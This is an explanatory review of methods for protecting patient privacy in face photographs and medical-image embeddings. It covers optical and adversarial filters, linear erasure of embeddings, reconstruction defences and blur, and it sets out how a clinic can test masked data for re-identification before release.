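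The clinic must store original photographs before it can filter them, so a thief could steal the originals. *PrivateEye*, by Boloor, Lin and colleagues, proposes filtering images with light instead. A stack of patterned layers in front of the camera's sensor bends the light so that the features for one task land in the top left corner of the picture and those for another land in the bottom right. The sensor reads only the corner for the chosen task, between 1% and 10% of the pixels, so the camera never creates a digital version of the original.

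Boloor and colleagues combine a filter with a mask and train the filter without an opposing model. They first train a smile classifier and a sex classifier on ordinary faces, then freeze both. Next they train the filter so that both classifiers still work on its pictures. An additional loss uses the two classifiers' attribution maps. It multiplies each score in a map by its distance from the corner of the image assigned to that task and sums the results, so the loss falls as the important features move towards the corner.

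They then trained three types of new classifier on the masked pictures. When the sensor read the smile corner, the classifiers recognised smiles about 91% of the time and sex 56% to 67% of the time (guessing gives 58%). When it read the other corner, they recognised sex 96% of the time and smiles 58% to 61% of the time (guessing gives 52%). A mask based on the attribution maps alone, without moving any features first, gave a much worse trade-off. This supports the argument for rewriting the images first, since the two tasks share pixels until the filter separates them.

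Some private information remained even in the right corner. Boloor and colleagues used adversarial training to choose which of its pixels to read. With 95% of pixels masked, this lowered recognition of sex from 64.5% to 59.6% and recognition of smiles by only 0.1 points. Adversarially training a mask for the whole picture did not work well.

The optical version is less capable than these results suggest. Boloor and colleagues simulated the optics in software, and the layers can only add and subtract light in fixed proportions. An ordinary small network made a better filter. It also kept working when faces moved by up to eight pixels in a 32 × 32 picture, while the optical layers leaked more. PrivateEye and an earlier optical system both recognised smiles about 85% of the time, but attackers inferred sex 62.7% of the time with PrivateEye and 75.2% with the earlier one.

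A clinic would get no benefit for photographs it already has. For new ones, it would have to do without the originals, which may be unacceptable if the originals belong in a medical record.

### Why a failed identity model proves little

Much of the team behind MaSS later argued that adversarially trained filters have a common weakness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, start from the way these methods estimate leakage. The estimate comes from the identity model's probabilities q, but the true leakage depends on the best possible probabilities, P. The difference between them is

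I(S;Z) − estimate = average of KL(P(s|Z) ‖ q(s|Z)) ≥ 0

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from P and is never negative, so the estimate is a lower bound on leakage. The filter can reduce the estimate by removing identity information or by making the identity model worse at finding it, and the loss doesn't show which has happened.

In an extreme case, a filter for the clinic of four patients might put a faint dot in a different corner for each patient. An identity model that did not use the dots would give each name a probability of 25%, so the estimated leakage would be zero, although the true leakage would be 2 bits. With further training the model might learn to detect the dots, but the filter could then replace them with another mark.

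To test for this, Chen and colleagues use what they call a *probing attack*, in which the attacker passes pictures labelled with people's names through the finished filter and trains a new classifier on the results. They applied it to six earlier methods, using phone motion data from 24 people. The filters had to hide each person's identity and sex but keep their activity recognizable. Without a filter, a classifier identified the right person 91.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% for guessing. On filtered data, the identity models from training were right 4.7% to 11.7% of the time, while new classifiers were right 31.9% to 48.4% of the time. Accuracy rose from 6.4% to 48.4% for MaSS, and from 11.7% to 37.5% for a method labelled ADV, which appears to be that of Bertran and colleagues.

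The attack assumes that the attacker can run the filter and has its training data. A laboratory might not meet either condition, but the clinic can't be sure of that, and it can easily run the attack itself before releasing anything.

### PASS: replacing each photograph with another

PASS does without an opponent. Chen and colleagues draw 4,096 samples from the training data as possible substitutes, and replace every photograph with one of them at random. A network turns each photograph x into an embedding f(x), and each substitute z has an embedding g(z) that is also adjusted in training. The probability of choosing z is proportional to

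e^(cos(f(x), g(z)) / 0.01)

where cos is the cosine similarity. Dividing by 0.01 makes small differences matter a great deal. A substitute whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to be chosen.

Training minimises three terms together:

−H(Z|S) + λ × (−log of the probability that the substitute has the right task label) + μ × H(Z|X)

The paper's printed formula subtracts the last two terms, but the derivation requires adding them. For simplicity, this version also omits a constant factor from the second term. The first term spreads the photographs with each secret label over many substitutes, so that photographs of men and women, for example, share the same substitutes. The second favours substitutes with the right expression. The third keeps the choice of substitutes for any single photograph narrow, which preserves other features.

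The first term limits leakage from above. With 4,096 substitutes, Z can carry at most 12 bits, so

I(S;Z) ≤ 12 − H(Z|S)

This is an advantage over a lower limit, but the upper limit covers only the photographs used to calculate it, and new ones may behave differently. Bringing it to zero would be difficult, because each patient's photographs would have to spread evenly over all 4,096 substitutes. With five photographs per patient, each photograph would need to spread over at least 819 substitutes on average, leaving very little of the original apart from its expression.

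Chen and colleagues tested PASS on 202,599 photographs from CelebA, hiding sex and keeping the labels "smiling" and "young". They also checked labels not used in training, including whether the mouth was open. They measured all the results with new classifiers trained on the released pictures.

| Attribute | Guessing | Original | PASS | MaSS | ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (hidden) | 59.4% | 98.9% | 61.3% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
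| Smiling (kept) | 50.8% | 92.9% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Young (kept) | 75.2% | 87.9% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| Mouth open (not used in training) | 51.1% | 94.0% | 79.9% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

PASS hid sex almost completely and kept smiles recognisable, but lost more information about whether the mouth was open. It still had trouble hiding one label while keeping a related one. When Chen and colleagues set it to hide both sex and smiling but preserve whether the mouth was open, a classifier still recognised smiles 70.0% of the time.

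Every released picture is a real photograph of somebody. If the substitutes come from a clinic's own files, as in the experiments, the release exposes those patients completely. To avoid this, the clinic would need substitutes showing actors or volunteers who had agreed to publication. A laboratory that wanted to train a classifier would then receive no pictures beyond those 4,096, and the clinic could send it the volunteers' labelled photographs instead. PASS makes more sense when the laboratory already has a classifier and the clinic wants results for each new patient. On the motion data, an existing activity classifier was right 96.5% of the time on the substitutes without retraining, compared with 97.8% on the originals, and a new classifier identified people no better than guessing would.

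### What the retests say about earlier filters

Chen and colleagues show convincingly that an identity model's failure during training is not evidence of privacy. All six methods retested on the motion data looked safe by that measure, but none was safe. This doesn't show that adversarial training always fails. Their formula allows for a gap between estimated and true leakage but doesn't determine its size, and Wu and colleagues used restarts and ensembles to reduce identification by newly trained networks from 98.9% to 42.5%. One of the six retested methods, PPDAR, is later work from Wu's group, but the account of the retests doesn't mention restarts or ensembles.

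The two papers report very different results for MaSS on faces. In the MaSS paper, a newly trained classifier inferred sex from filtered faces 60.3% of the time, compared with 52.4% for guessing. In the PASS paper, the figure was 97.7%. The MaSS paper used small grey images, while the PASS paper used larger colour ones, and the filters had to preserve different labels. The filter in the MaSS paper was trained for 4,000 passes through its data. The PASS paper lists 50 passes through a larger dataset for face filters, which may have been too few for an adversarial method.

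The PASS paper also reports each earlier method at only one setting on faces. On CelebA, several of these filters had hardly any effect on any attribute, much like Bertran and colleagues' filter at a weight of 0.30. A higher weight on privacy might have produced a very different result, so a fair comparison would need the whole range of settings for each method.

Neither MaSS nor PASS hid identity in face photographs, and hiding a trait such as sex is a different problem from hiding identity. When PASS hid the sex of 60 speakers in voice recordings, a classifier could still identify the speaker 49.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues counted this as a success because they wanted to keep the other attributes. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* found that other attributes leaked in faces. The same leakage appeared in census records for two of the four sensitive attributes tested,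 even with a network trained adversarially to hide one attribute. A clinic therefore has to train its filter to hide the patient's identity from the start.

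## Sharing feature vectors instead of images

A laboratory that classifies expressions may not need pictures. The clinic can run each photograph through a *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, and send only the embedding. An embedding of 768 numbers takes up about 3 kilobytes. To separate smiles from grimaces, the laboratory can train a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results plus a constant, so it has only 769 values to learn. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) write that hospitals increasingly share embeddings because this lowers storage, transmission and training costs, and they point to a public release of chest X-ray embeddings. Withholding the photographs does not make the patients anonymous.

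### Why embeddings still identify people

Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, tested five encoders that had not been trained to recognise people. For each brain scan, they checked whether the nearest embedding among all the other scans came from the same patient. On OASIS-2, which has 150 patients scanned over several years, the riskiest encoder found the right patient 92.1% of the time, compared with 0.7% for guessing. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs scored 82.4%. The safest, trained to outline organs, scored 13.9% on OASIS-2 but 77.5% on MIRIAD, which has 69 patients with more scans each, some only two weeks apart.

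Fifteen hand-chosen brain measurements were enough to match 75% of the OASIS-2 scans, so a short list of numbers is not necessarily safer than a long one.

The same risk applies to faces. According to *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025), the general-purpose models CLIP and DINOv2 identify faces well above chance without further training, though less accurately than dedicated face-recognition models.

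Keeping the encoder secret is weak protection. Two models give the same face different numbers, but Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, found that a single matrix can often translate one set into the other. An attacker can calculate the matrix from photographs embedded by both models, even if they don't show the people the attacker wants to find. For 150 people left out of the calculation, translating CLIP's embeddings into those of another general-purpose model, ALIGN, raised correct matches from 0.2% to 94.6%. That figure may overstate the attack's accuracy, because the gallery as defined does not exclude the query photograph. In a separate test on pairs of photographs, the translated embeddings matched 57% of same-person pairs at a setting that wrongly matched 1% of different-person pairs.

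### Erasing a direction

The clinic can try to remove the sensitive information before release. The simplest method treats each embedding as a point in space and works in three steps:

1. Find the direction in which the average embeddings of the two sensitive groups differ.
2. Subtract from every embedding its component in that direction.
3. Retrain the task classifier on what remains.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and Ana and Ben each smile in half of their photographs. A smile differs from a grimace by (5, 0) on average, and Ana differs from Ben by (4, 3). The angle between these differences is about 37°. The identity direction, scaled to length 1, is v = (0.8, 0.6), and erasure changes each embedding e to

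e′ = e − (e · v) v

The difference between Ana and Ben becomes (4, 3) − 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0, 0), so their averages coincide. The difference between a smile and a grimace becomes (5, 0) − 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, −2.4), which has length 3 instead of 5. If photographs also vary at random with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction, the best classifier's accuracy at distinguishing Ana's smiles from her grimaces drops from 89% to 77%.

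Erasure leaves the task difference with a share of its length equal to the sine of its angle to the erased direction. It removes none of the task signal at 90° and all of it at 0°. Retraining the classifier can't recover the loss in this example, because only one direction is left. In a vector of 768 numbers, other directions may carry some of the same task information, and a retrained classifier can use them.

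LEACE, a widely used eraser, refines the second step so that it changes the embeddings as little as possible:

e′ = e − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (e − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding and Σ describes how the embedding's numbers vary together. From right to left in the formula, LEACE centres the embedding, rescales it so that the data spread equally in every direction, picks out the sensitive component with P, and reverses the rescaling. It then subtracts the result from the original embedding. Afterwards the two groups have identical averages, and no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. This guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to fit LEACE.

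### Leakage overall and within a task class

Equal averages can conceal a difference when the task and the sensitive attribute are linked. Suppose now that Ana, who is often in pain, grimaces in 80% of her photographs and Ben in 20% of his. After erasure, a score computed from the embedding might have these averages:

| | Smile | Grimace | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
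| Ana | −3 | 2 | 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2 = 1 |

Ana's and Ben's overall averages are equal, as LEACE requires. But Ben still scores 3 points higher than Ana among both grimaces and smiles, so a laboratory that knows the expression can tell them apart. Expressions are also harder to classify, because Ben's smiles and Ana's grimaces, the most common pictures of each person, are now 2 points apart instead of 5.

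He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. Overall leakage is what the embeddings reveal about the attribute across everyone, including whatever follows from the task label alone. Leakage within a task class is what they reveal among images with the same label. If the label and the attribute are linked, no released embeddings can hide both kinds from linear classifiers and still let a linear classifier do the task. When the label already reveals something about the attribute, as age group does, the owner gains little by hiding that information in the embeddings, so leakage within a class is the better target.

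Their alternative, TC-LEACE, finds the sensitive direction separately within each task class and removes both directions from every embedding. In the example, Ana's smiles would score the same as Ben's, and her grimaces the same as his. Her overall average would still differ from his, but only because she grimaces more.

### Chest tubes and face attributes

The main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The authorised task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The attacker knew whether the patient had a tube for some of the released embeddings and had to infer it for the rest.

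The scores below are AUROC values. The attacker's AUROC is the chance that a random X-ray with a tube scores higher than a random one without, so random guessing gives 0.5. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives 0.886, because 88% of X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others.

| | Unaltered | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube inferred, overall | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
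| Tube inferred, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

With LEACE, the attacker still reached 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, even though LEACE passed two common checks. A linear classifier trained and tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, and the overall attack scored lower than using the diagnosis alone.

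Two other erasers did no better. SPLINCE, which also preserves the link between embedding and task, gave almost the same results as LEACE for retrained linear classifiers. *Orthogonalisation*, which subtracts the average difference between the groups using each image's own attribute label, raised a neural-network attacker's score within a diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944. Its correction depends on the secret, as does a mask chosen from the clinic's records.

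TC-LEACE mainly helped preserve task performance, cutting the linear classifier's loss by 76%. When fitted on other patients, it protected no better than LEACE against nonlinear attackers. It protected better when He and colleagues fitted it on the embeddings to be released, with the neural-network attacker scoring 0.655 within a diagnosis, compared with 0.740 for LEACE. Fitting it this way is possible for a clinic making a single release, but not for one that keeps admitting patients.

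The same comparison on CelebA used four encoders and 85 pairs of face attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, attackers scored between 0.860 and 0.900 within a task class and kept 91.5% to 97.3% of their original advantage over guessing. TC-LEACE preserved task performance better when the two attributes were strongly linked, but the gain over all pairs was not statistically significant.

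### Whether the finding carries over to identity

Every attribute in these experiments had two values. He and colleagues used the names in CelebA only to ensure that no person's photographs appeared in both the training and test data, and never tried to erase identity.

Identity would be harder to erase than an attribute with only two groups. Linear erasure makes the groups' average embeddings equal, which requires removing one direction for two groups but up to 999 for 1,000 patients. The embeddings have only 768 dimensions, so erasure could delete everything. With 100 patients, it would remove at most 99 directions, but the guarantee of equal averages would not extend to other patients.

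How much erasing identity harms classification also depends on the task. If every patient belongs to one age group, giving all patients the same average also gives both age groups the same average, so a linear classifier can't tell the groups apart. Erasing only the differences between patients in the same age group would avoid this. The problem doesn't arise for expressions that are balanced within each patient, but a nonlinear recogniser could still identify the patients. LEACE left most of the information about single facial attributes in place, and a combination of such attributes can identify a person, so identity would very likely survive too.

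A clinic can't tell how well feature vectors identify patients by testing whether they reveal an attribute such as sex. In the brain scans, the encoder that was best at matching patients was the worst at revealing sex, at 67.7% on OASIS-2, while the encoder that was worst at matching patients revealed sex 86.3% of the time.

### TrustCLIP: training against reconstruction

Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TrustCLIP*, address a different danger, that somebody will turn the embeddings back into pictures. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, describes an image with 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. TrustCLIP passes each vector through a small network that adds a correction, which starts at zero and grows during training. The network minimises

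task loss − λ × reconstruction error

An image generator produces the reconstruction from the corrected vectors. This is adversarial training, as with the image filters, except that the opponent is the generator, which reconstructs the image instead of identifying the person and stays fixed during training. Athanasiou and colleagues retrain the generator afterwards on protected vectors to see how much more it can recover.

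The task was to sort photographs into 397 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and hospital rooms. The best setting was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.4% for unprotected vectors. The paper reports that all settings stayed within 0.5 points of the unprotected accuracy, but its detailed results show that only two of the eight did, and the worst scored 78.5%. At the best setting, the perceptual distance between original and reconstruction rose from 0.21 to 0.51. Another setting reached 0.80 with 82.8% accuracy. Random noise that moved the vectors equally far gave a distance of 0.64 but reduced accuracy to 12.5%, so the choice of what to remove matters.

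The retrained generator recovered slightly more from protected vectors than the original generator did, but much less than from unprotected vectors. The protection was weaker against a plain convolutional decoder, for which the distance rose only from 0.36 to 0.45. Athanasiou and colleagues count this as a failed attack, but the decoder's reconstructions from unprotected vectors were not very faithful either.

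The scene classifier uses only the average of the 257 vectors. An owner with one such task could release just that average and withhold the individual vectors.

### Reconstruction against recognition

A vector that can't be used to rebuild a face can still be good enough to match it. A recognisable portrait requires the shape and position of every feature, whereas picking one patient out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. For example, *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) translated embeddings from face recognisers into the form that an image generator expects. The resulting faces did not preserve identity, although they agreed with the originals on 76% to 83% of seven attributes, such as glasses, beard and age band, compared with about 60% for unrelated faces.

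The generator caused the poor reconstructions. Even when it received the embeddings it was designed for, recognisers scored its faces at only 0.10 to 0.17 similarity to the originals, compared with about 0.5 for two real photographs of one person and about 0.08 for photographs of different people. The recognisers' own embeddings matched people well throughout. Other generators do better, and *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes recent methods whose reconstructions reliably pass face verification.

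If R is any picture that an attacker draws from the release Z alone, then

I(S;R) ≤ I(S;Z)

A recognisable reconstruction therefore proves that the embedding leaks identity, while an unrecognisable one proves nothing about the embedding.

This limits what TrustCLIP offers a clinic. On celebrity photographs, software found a face in 19.8% of reconstructions from protected vectors, compared with 70.2% from unprotected ones. In the faces it found, similarity to the original person was no better than chance with protection and barely better without it. Unprotected CLIP embeddings can identify people, so this measure would have missed the leak in either case. A linear classifier identified hair colour correctly from the protected vectors 89.9% of the time, down from 91.4% without protection. Athanasiou and colleagues did not train a recogniser to identify people from the protected vectors, which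 is the experiment a clinic would need.

### When to send embeddings and when to send masked images

Embeddings are the better release when the task is settled, the clinic supplies the labels, and the laboratory wants to train a small classifier with little compute. They also hide tattoos, bedrooms and bandages from casual viewers, especially when protected against reconstruction. Before choosing an encoder, the clinic should measure how easily its embeddings can be matched to the same patient, since the brain-scan encoders differed widely on this. It should also release no more of the encoder's output than the task needs. Using a later layer of a network trained for the task does not reliably protect patients, because *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* found unintended leakage at whichever layer the attacker saw.

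Masked images are better than feature vectors when people have to label the pictures or when the laboratory wants to train its own network from scratch. The clinic can also check masked images for a forgotten name badge, which nobody can spot in a list of 768 numbers. Masking works particularly well when the task requires seeing skin rather than facial features. *How much of a face is a face* found that hiding the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth together protected patients much better than a bar over the eyes, while leaving large areas of skin visible for dermatology.

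The clinic can also combine the two methods by masking each photograph and sending only the embedding of the masked picture. Computing an embedding can't add identity information, so if the masked pictures stay within a limit in bits, their embeddings do too. Accuracy will probably drop, because most encoders were trained on complete pictures and may poorly represent a face with black patches.

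## Testing the masked data before release

Whichever masking method it used, the clinic should try to identify patients from the exact files the laboratory would receive, and check the result against its limit, such as 1% of patients identified, before sending anything. In *FDeID-Toolbox*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) ran the same tests on 17 methods and on some combinations of them. One method, which swaps each face for a similar one, protected 94% of faces by itself. When they added faint adversarial noise as a second step, the figure fell to 47%, and the pictures became much closer to the originals. Testing each step separately would have missed this drop, which probably came from some other part of the pipeline, since noise alone can't bring back a face.

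The clinic can run its tests in this order:

1. Keep some patients out of the building of the mask, and test on them.
2. Measure the task with an existing classifier and with one trained on masked images.
3. Search for patients with recognisers that played no part in building the mask.
4. Retrain a recogniser on masked images and search again.
5. Compare every identification rate with chance.
6. Repeat the count for the worst-protected patients and for each group of patients.

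### Splitting the photographs by person

A filter may hide the patients it was trained on better than it hides new ones, so it must be tested on patients who were not in its training set. The task classifier must also be tested on new patients. If one patient grimaces in most of her photographs and appears in both the training and test sets, the classifier can score well by recognising her rather than the grimace.

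A recogniser needs to be trained on one group of people and tested on another. It learns how faces differ from the first group, and the tester divides each person's photographs in the second group between the gallery and the probes. Hanisch and colleagues retrained a recogniser on 9,000 people and tested it on 1,000 others, with three quarters of each test person's pictures in the gallery. A clinic doesn't have 9,000 extra patients for training, but it can apply its own mask to a public collection of named faces and use that instead.

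The number of test patients limits how low an identification rate the clinic can claim. Suppose it tests one photograph from each of 300 patients and the recogniser identifies nobody. If the true rate were 1%, this would still happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the clinic needs roughly 300 patients to claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, even with a perfect result. Extra photographs of the same patients add less evidence than extra patients, because a recogniser that fails on one picture of a patient will often fail on the next.

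### Measuring the task twice

An existing classifier may do worse on masked pictures because the mask has removed the expression, or merely because the pictures look unfamiliar. Retraining it on masked pictures helps to tell these causes apart. If the existing classifier drops from 90% to 55% but a retrained one reaches 86%, the mask has kept most of the expression, and a laboratory willing to retrain can use the pictures. If both score near 50%, the mask has probably removed the expression. If the laboratory plans to use the retrained classifier on ordinary photographs, the clinic should also test it on unmasked pictures.

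If a clinic retrains the classifier on masked images before measuring usefulness, it also has to retrain the recogniser on them before measuring privacy. Otherwise only the classifier will have adapted to the mask, and the mask will seem to protect privacy better than it does.

### Trying recognisers not used to build the mask

EDI-Anon stops distorting a photograph when one recogniser gets the name wrong, so that recogniser's failure doesn't show that others would fail too. The same problem affects systems that use a recogniser internally. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) tested FIVA, which replaces faces with the help of a recogniser called ArcFace. They set six recognisers to a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. ArcFace matched none of the replaced faces to the originals, while FaceNet matched 0.84%, about eight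 times the false match rate. A clinic that allowed up to 0.5% of faces to be matched would have accepted FIVA if it had tested only with ArcFace, but rejected it if it had used FaceNet.

The gap is wider for adversarial noise. Wei, Yu and Zhao used ArcFace to compute noise by the MI-FGSM method. The noise protected 16.5% of faces against ArcFace, 5.8% against CosFace and 1.9% against AdaFace. *InfoScrub* (Wang, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) had described a similar weakness in networks that edit facial attributes. A network trained against one fixed classifier could learn to erase only the bridge of a pair of glasses, which was enough to fool that classifier but left the glasses recognisable to others.

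The best recogniser for ordinary photographs isn't always the best for masked ones. Hanisch and colleagues' tests included Eigenfaces, an old method that describes each face as a mixture of standard patterns. It was the worst recogniser they tested on clear pictures but beat most of the others on blurred ones. The clinic should therefore choose recognisers of different designs and judge the mask by the highest identification rate, since an attacker needs only one that works.

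### Why a recogniser trained on clean images overstates privacy

Hanisch and colleagues use the example of shuffled photographs to explain why so many published tests exaggerate privacy. If the clinic cuts every photograph into square blocks and shuffles them in the same way each time, a recogniser trained on ordinary faces will fail, because it relies on the eyes being above the nose. But the shuffled picture still contains all the information in the original, and a recogniser trained on shuffled pictures can learn the new position of the eyes.

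These invented figures show how two masks might compare in a clinic of 1,000 patients with a limit of 1%:

| Patient identified by (invented figures) | Mask A | Mask B |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Recogniser trained on clean images | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Recogniser retrained on masked images | 61% | 0.9% |

Both masks pass the first recogniser's test, and Mask A looks like the safer choice. Only Mask B passes the second.

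An attacker can adapt to masking by filling an ordinary recogniser's gallery with masked pictures, so that it compares masked pictures with each other, or, with more effort, by retraining the network itself. In experiments by Hanisch and colleagues, ordinary recognisers with masked galleries identified fewer than 30% of people under nearly every masking method. A retrained ArcFace exceeded 60% on blurred faces, even though the blur was heavy, with a kernel 101 pixels wide on pictures 224 pixels wide.

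Retraining the recogniser on altered pictures doesn't always help the attacker. For CIAGAN, which replaces the face with an invented one, the recogniser did best when trained on clear pictures. For a method that turns random pixels grey, a training set with 75% altered pictures worked better than one with 100%. The clinic should test several mixtures of clear and altered training pictures and use the highest recognition rate as its result.

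Some protection survives adaptation. *CamPro* (2024) describes a camera that produces protected images itself. Filling the gallery with the camera's images raised identification only from 0.3% to 0.6% on one face collection and from 0.6% to 1.3% on another. A retrained network learned its training pictures but still did poorly on new ones. This is encouraging, though a network can also fail because it had too few pictures or unsuitable settings. The clinic can check its own attack by running the same training procedure on unmasked photographs, where it ought to succeed. Even then, a failed attack gives only a lower limit on leakage, as the retests in *PASS* showed for image filters.

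### Chance and the worst-protected patients

The clinic needs two baselines, the chance rate and the success rate of somebody who knows only the task label. The second matters for tasks such as age group. With 1,000 patients in ten equal age bands, knowing the band gives a 1% success rate, so a recogniser with the same rate may be detecting only the age band.

An average identification rate can hide a patient who is easy to identify, so the clinic must then look for the people whom the mask protects worst. To do this, Hanisch and colleagues selected the people whom a recogniser identified most easily from the altered pictures. For groups of 15 to 500 people, the identification rate was more than ten percentage points higher than for the best of ten random selections. With only three people, where a guess is right a third of the time, a method that averages faces left about 60% of people identifiable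 in random groups and about 90% in the selected group. Such small groups are realistic, since a laboratory worker may know which three patients came on Tuesday.

The clinic should also report rates by age, sex and skin tone, and for patients with scars or other unusual features. Wei, Yu and Zhao list their limited analysis of such groups as a weakness. Results for small groups need caution. If a recogniser identifies none of 40 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, by the same reasoning as before. The clinic couldn't then claim to have ruled out a leak, although the result isn't evidence of one.

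### Blur, pixelation and black boxes

Gaussian blur is still the standard way to hide faces in public image collections. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan et al., 2025) compared it with pixelation, DP-Pix (pixelation plus random noise), and a black box over the private region.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. With exact arithmetic, different pictures always give different blurred results, so no identity information disappears. Real software rounds its results, which loses a little. To reverse the blur, Mahloujifar and colleagues began with random noise x and adjusted it until blurring it reproduced the released picture y. They minimised

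‖y − blur(x)‖

The attack requires knowing the software and its settings, which some data owners publish. It doesn't work on pixelation, because a vast number of pictures have the same block averages. The pixelated picture is one of them, so it already fits perfectly and nothing directs the search towards the original.

They demonstrated the reversal on blurred faces but, for ethical reasons, did not measure whether anyone could be recognised. They scored the attacks on digits and licence plates instead. The table shows how often a classifier correctly read digits from photographed house numbers. The last column is for a classifier trained on pictures obscured in the same way.

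| Method | Before reversal | After reversal | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, smaller radius | 56.8% | 84.2% | 84.0% |
| Blur, larger radius | 29.6% | 55.4% | 72.0% |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 blocks | 25.9% | 25.9% | 55.1% |
| DP-Pix, 4 × 4 blocks | 21.1% | 25.9% | 49.2% |
| Pixelation, 2 × 2 blocks | 19.6% | 19.6% | 23.8% |

Pixelation with 4 × 4 blocks resisted reversal but not a retrained classifier. The difference was even larger for handwritten digits, with 23.4% identified correctly after reversal and 83.5% with a retrained classifier. Even when a handwritten digit was reduced to a single shade of grey, 22% of answers were correct, compared with about 10% for guessing. Mahloujifar and colleagues consider retraining less realistic because the attacker needs obscured pictures with correct labels. A laboratory that knows the clinic's method could make such pictures from any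 public collection, so the clinic shouldn't dismiss the attack.

To measure how useful masked images are for training, researchers hid the faces in large image collections and trained new models on them. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects and animals, accuracy was 75.9% with untouched faces and between 75.0% and 75.4% with the four masking methods. Scores for estimating body pose fell by one to two and a half points. The researchers recommend pixelation or DP-Pix in place of Gaussian blur.

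That is good advice for street scenes in which faces are incidental. It doesn't help a clinic choose a mask that preserves facial expressions, because recognising objects rarely depends on faces. The pixelation in the usefulness tests replaced each face with a single colour, which would remove any smile. The results on ten digits also don't show how many patients a recogniser could identify from 16 coloured blocks.

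### Seventeen methods under the same conditions

Wei, Yu and Zhao ran recognisers on altered faces and measured protection as the share that a recogniser no longer matched to the originals. They measured usefulness on six tasks: age, gender, ethnicity, expression, facial landmarks and pulse. No method combined protection above 90%, a relative loss under 2% on every task, and image quality above 35 decibels. Image quality here means closeness to the original, and 35 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5 grey levels out of 255.

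The ranges in this table cover three recognisers on one collection of faces. Expression accuracy comes from another collection.

| Method | Faces protected | Expression correct | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 70.5% | – |
| k-Same, k = 5 | 52–71% | 18.0% | 26.2 dB |
| k-Same-Select, k = 5 | 93–95% | 15.9% | 24.3 dB |
| k-Same-Furthest, k = 10 | 93–95% | 15.4% | 23.7 dB |
| CIAGAN | 47–60% | 29.0% | 25.7 dB |
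| Chameleon (adversarial noise) | 0.4–7% | 70.3% | 41.3 dB |

k-Same releases an average of similar faces. k-Same-Select instead substitutes one of those faces, and k-Same-Furthest substitutes the least similar of them. Both substitution methods hide identity well, but the released face has the substitute's expression, and guessing among seven expressions would be right about 14% of the time. They also expose the real people whose faces are used as substitutes. CIAGAN was mediocre at both hiding identity and preserving expression.

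A clinic could reasonably drop the quality requirement, since a classifier doesn't need pictures that match the originals to within a few grey levels. It could also ignore the five tasks other than expression recognition. Even then, none of these methods would be suitable, because those above 90% protection left expression accuracy close to guessing. But the classifiers were fixed, so the test may underrate methods that keep the expression in an unfamiliar form.

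Published scores are also a poor substitute for the clinic's own test. CIAGAN protected at least 93% of faces in *How Private is Private?*, but only 47% to 77% here, depending on the recogniser and the collection. On one collection, a recogniser comparing black-masked faces with originals was right 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet the mask's protection score was 0.03%. These results can't both be right, because the first implies that the mask hid almost every identity and the second that it hid almost none. The clinic can catch such faults by including two controls: completely black pictures, on which the recogniser should do no better than chance, and unmasked photographs, on which it should be highly accurate.

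### What a face mask leaves behind

In *PRIVATEEDIT*, Tamboli, Punyamoorty and colleagues (2026) black out the inner face on the user's device before sending a photograph to a commercial image editor. They asked three AI models (Gemini, Grok and LLaMA) to infer personal traits from 100 celebrity photographs and measured their performance with an F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds every case without false alarms.

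| Share of the face mask applied | Gender | Age group | Moustache | Brown eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

The full mask hid eye colour fairly well but barely hid gender, which the models could infer from hair, jawline and clothing. Tamboli and colleagues nevertheless state that the masked picture contains zero information about facial identity, because they assume that identity lies only within the face region. Their own results show that this gives patients little protection, since a patient's gender narrows the list of candidates whichever part of the picture reveals it. They do acknowledge that the method leaves documents, landmarks, tattoos and birthmarks visible.

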